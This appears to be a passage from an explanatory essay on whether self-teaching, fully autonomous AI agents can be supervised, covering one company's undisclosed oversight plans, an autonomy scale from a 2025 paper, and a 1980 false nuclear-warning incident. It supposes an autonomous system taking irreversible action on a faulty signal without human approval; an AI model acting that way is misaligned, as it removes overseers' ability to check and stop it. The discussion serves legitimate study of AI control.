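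Published accounts of the company contain much more about its ambitions than about how it would supervise the systems it hopes to build. Sovereign AI (2026), a UK government fund that invested in Ineffable and offers it access to the country's largest AI supercomputers, describes systems that learn continuously and go beyond human knowledge. Neither its announcement nor Huang and Lin's discusses how people would check or stop such a system, and neither reports any experimental results from the company. When Kahn asked about the new staff, Ineffable confirmed the hires and declined to comment further.

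Silver has discussed safety on the podcast and, as Byrnes acknowledges, has supported the statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Byrnes complains that this concern has not led to a technical plan that others can examine.

It is also unclear how the 2025 paper's safeguards would fit the company's plan. The two-level reward needs feedback from users, which a system that learns without any human data could receive only later, after it had acquired many of its abilities. Huang and Lin write that the agent will learn in a world built to teach it. If that world is simulated, the slow pace of real trials would not limit the agent during training.

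Sutton has taken a somewhat different direction at Oak Lab. In the interview with Sequoia Capital, he and Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake" and argue that an agent has to keep updating what it knows. An agent that learns mainly in the real world would be subject to the natural brake, but it would keep changing after its release, so people who inspected it in January could not assume that their findings still applied in June.

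### The case against fully autonomous agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) reject the project's end goal in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They rank systems by how much control people give up. At the lowest level, a model processes text without influencing what the surrounding program does next. Higher up, it chooses which tools to use and, higher still, which steps to take. At the highest level, it can write and run new code and is not limited to actions that people have approved. They argue that the risks to people grow with each increase in autonomy, and that the benefits of the highest level do not justify its risks.

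In 1980, American computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews went to their aircraft before people compared different warning systems and found the error. A system that could respond by itself might have acted on the faulty signal.

The example directly challenges the idea that measurements can replace human judgement. The false warning was a signal from the environment, and people prevented a disaster by doubting it. In Silver and Sutton's scheme, feedback arrives after the agent has acted, which would have been too late. The example supports requiring human approval for irreversible decisions, but it less clearly supports a ban on every fully autonomous agent, since a program that can write and run any code inside a sealed simulator has few ways to hurt anybody.

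Mitchell and colleagues' scale also measures what a system is allowed to do, not how it learned. AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go without any human games, but it could only place stones on a board. A language model trained almost entirely on human text can have far more autonomy if somebody gives it a bank account and permission to run programs. Removing the expert from training therefore does not by itself make an agent fully autonomous.

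The agents in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* would teach themselves, and they would also act in the real world for years because their rewards come from there. Limiting what such an agent may do also limits what it can learn. A science agent that needs permission for each experiment would be easier to stop but would make discoveries more slowly, so its designers would have to decide how to balance control against the speed of discovery.
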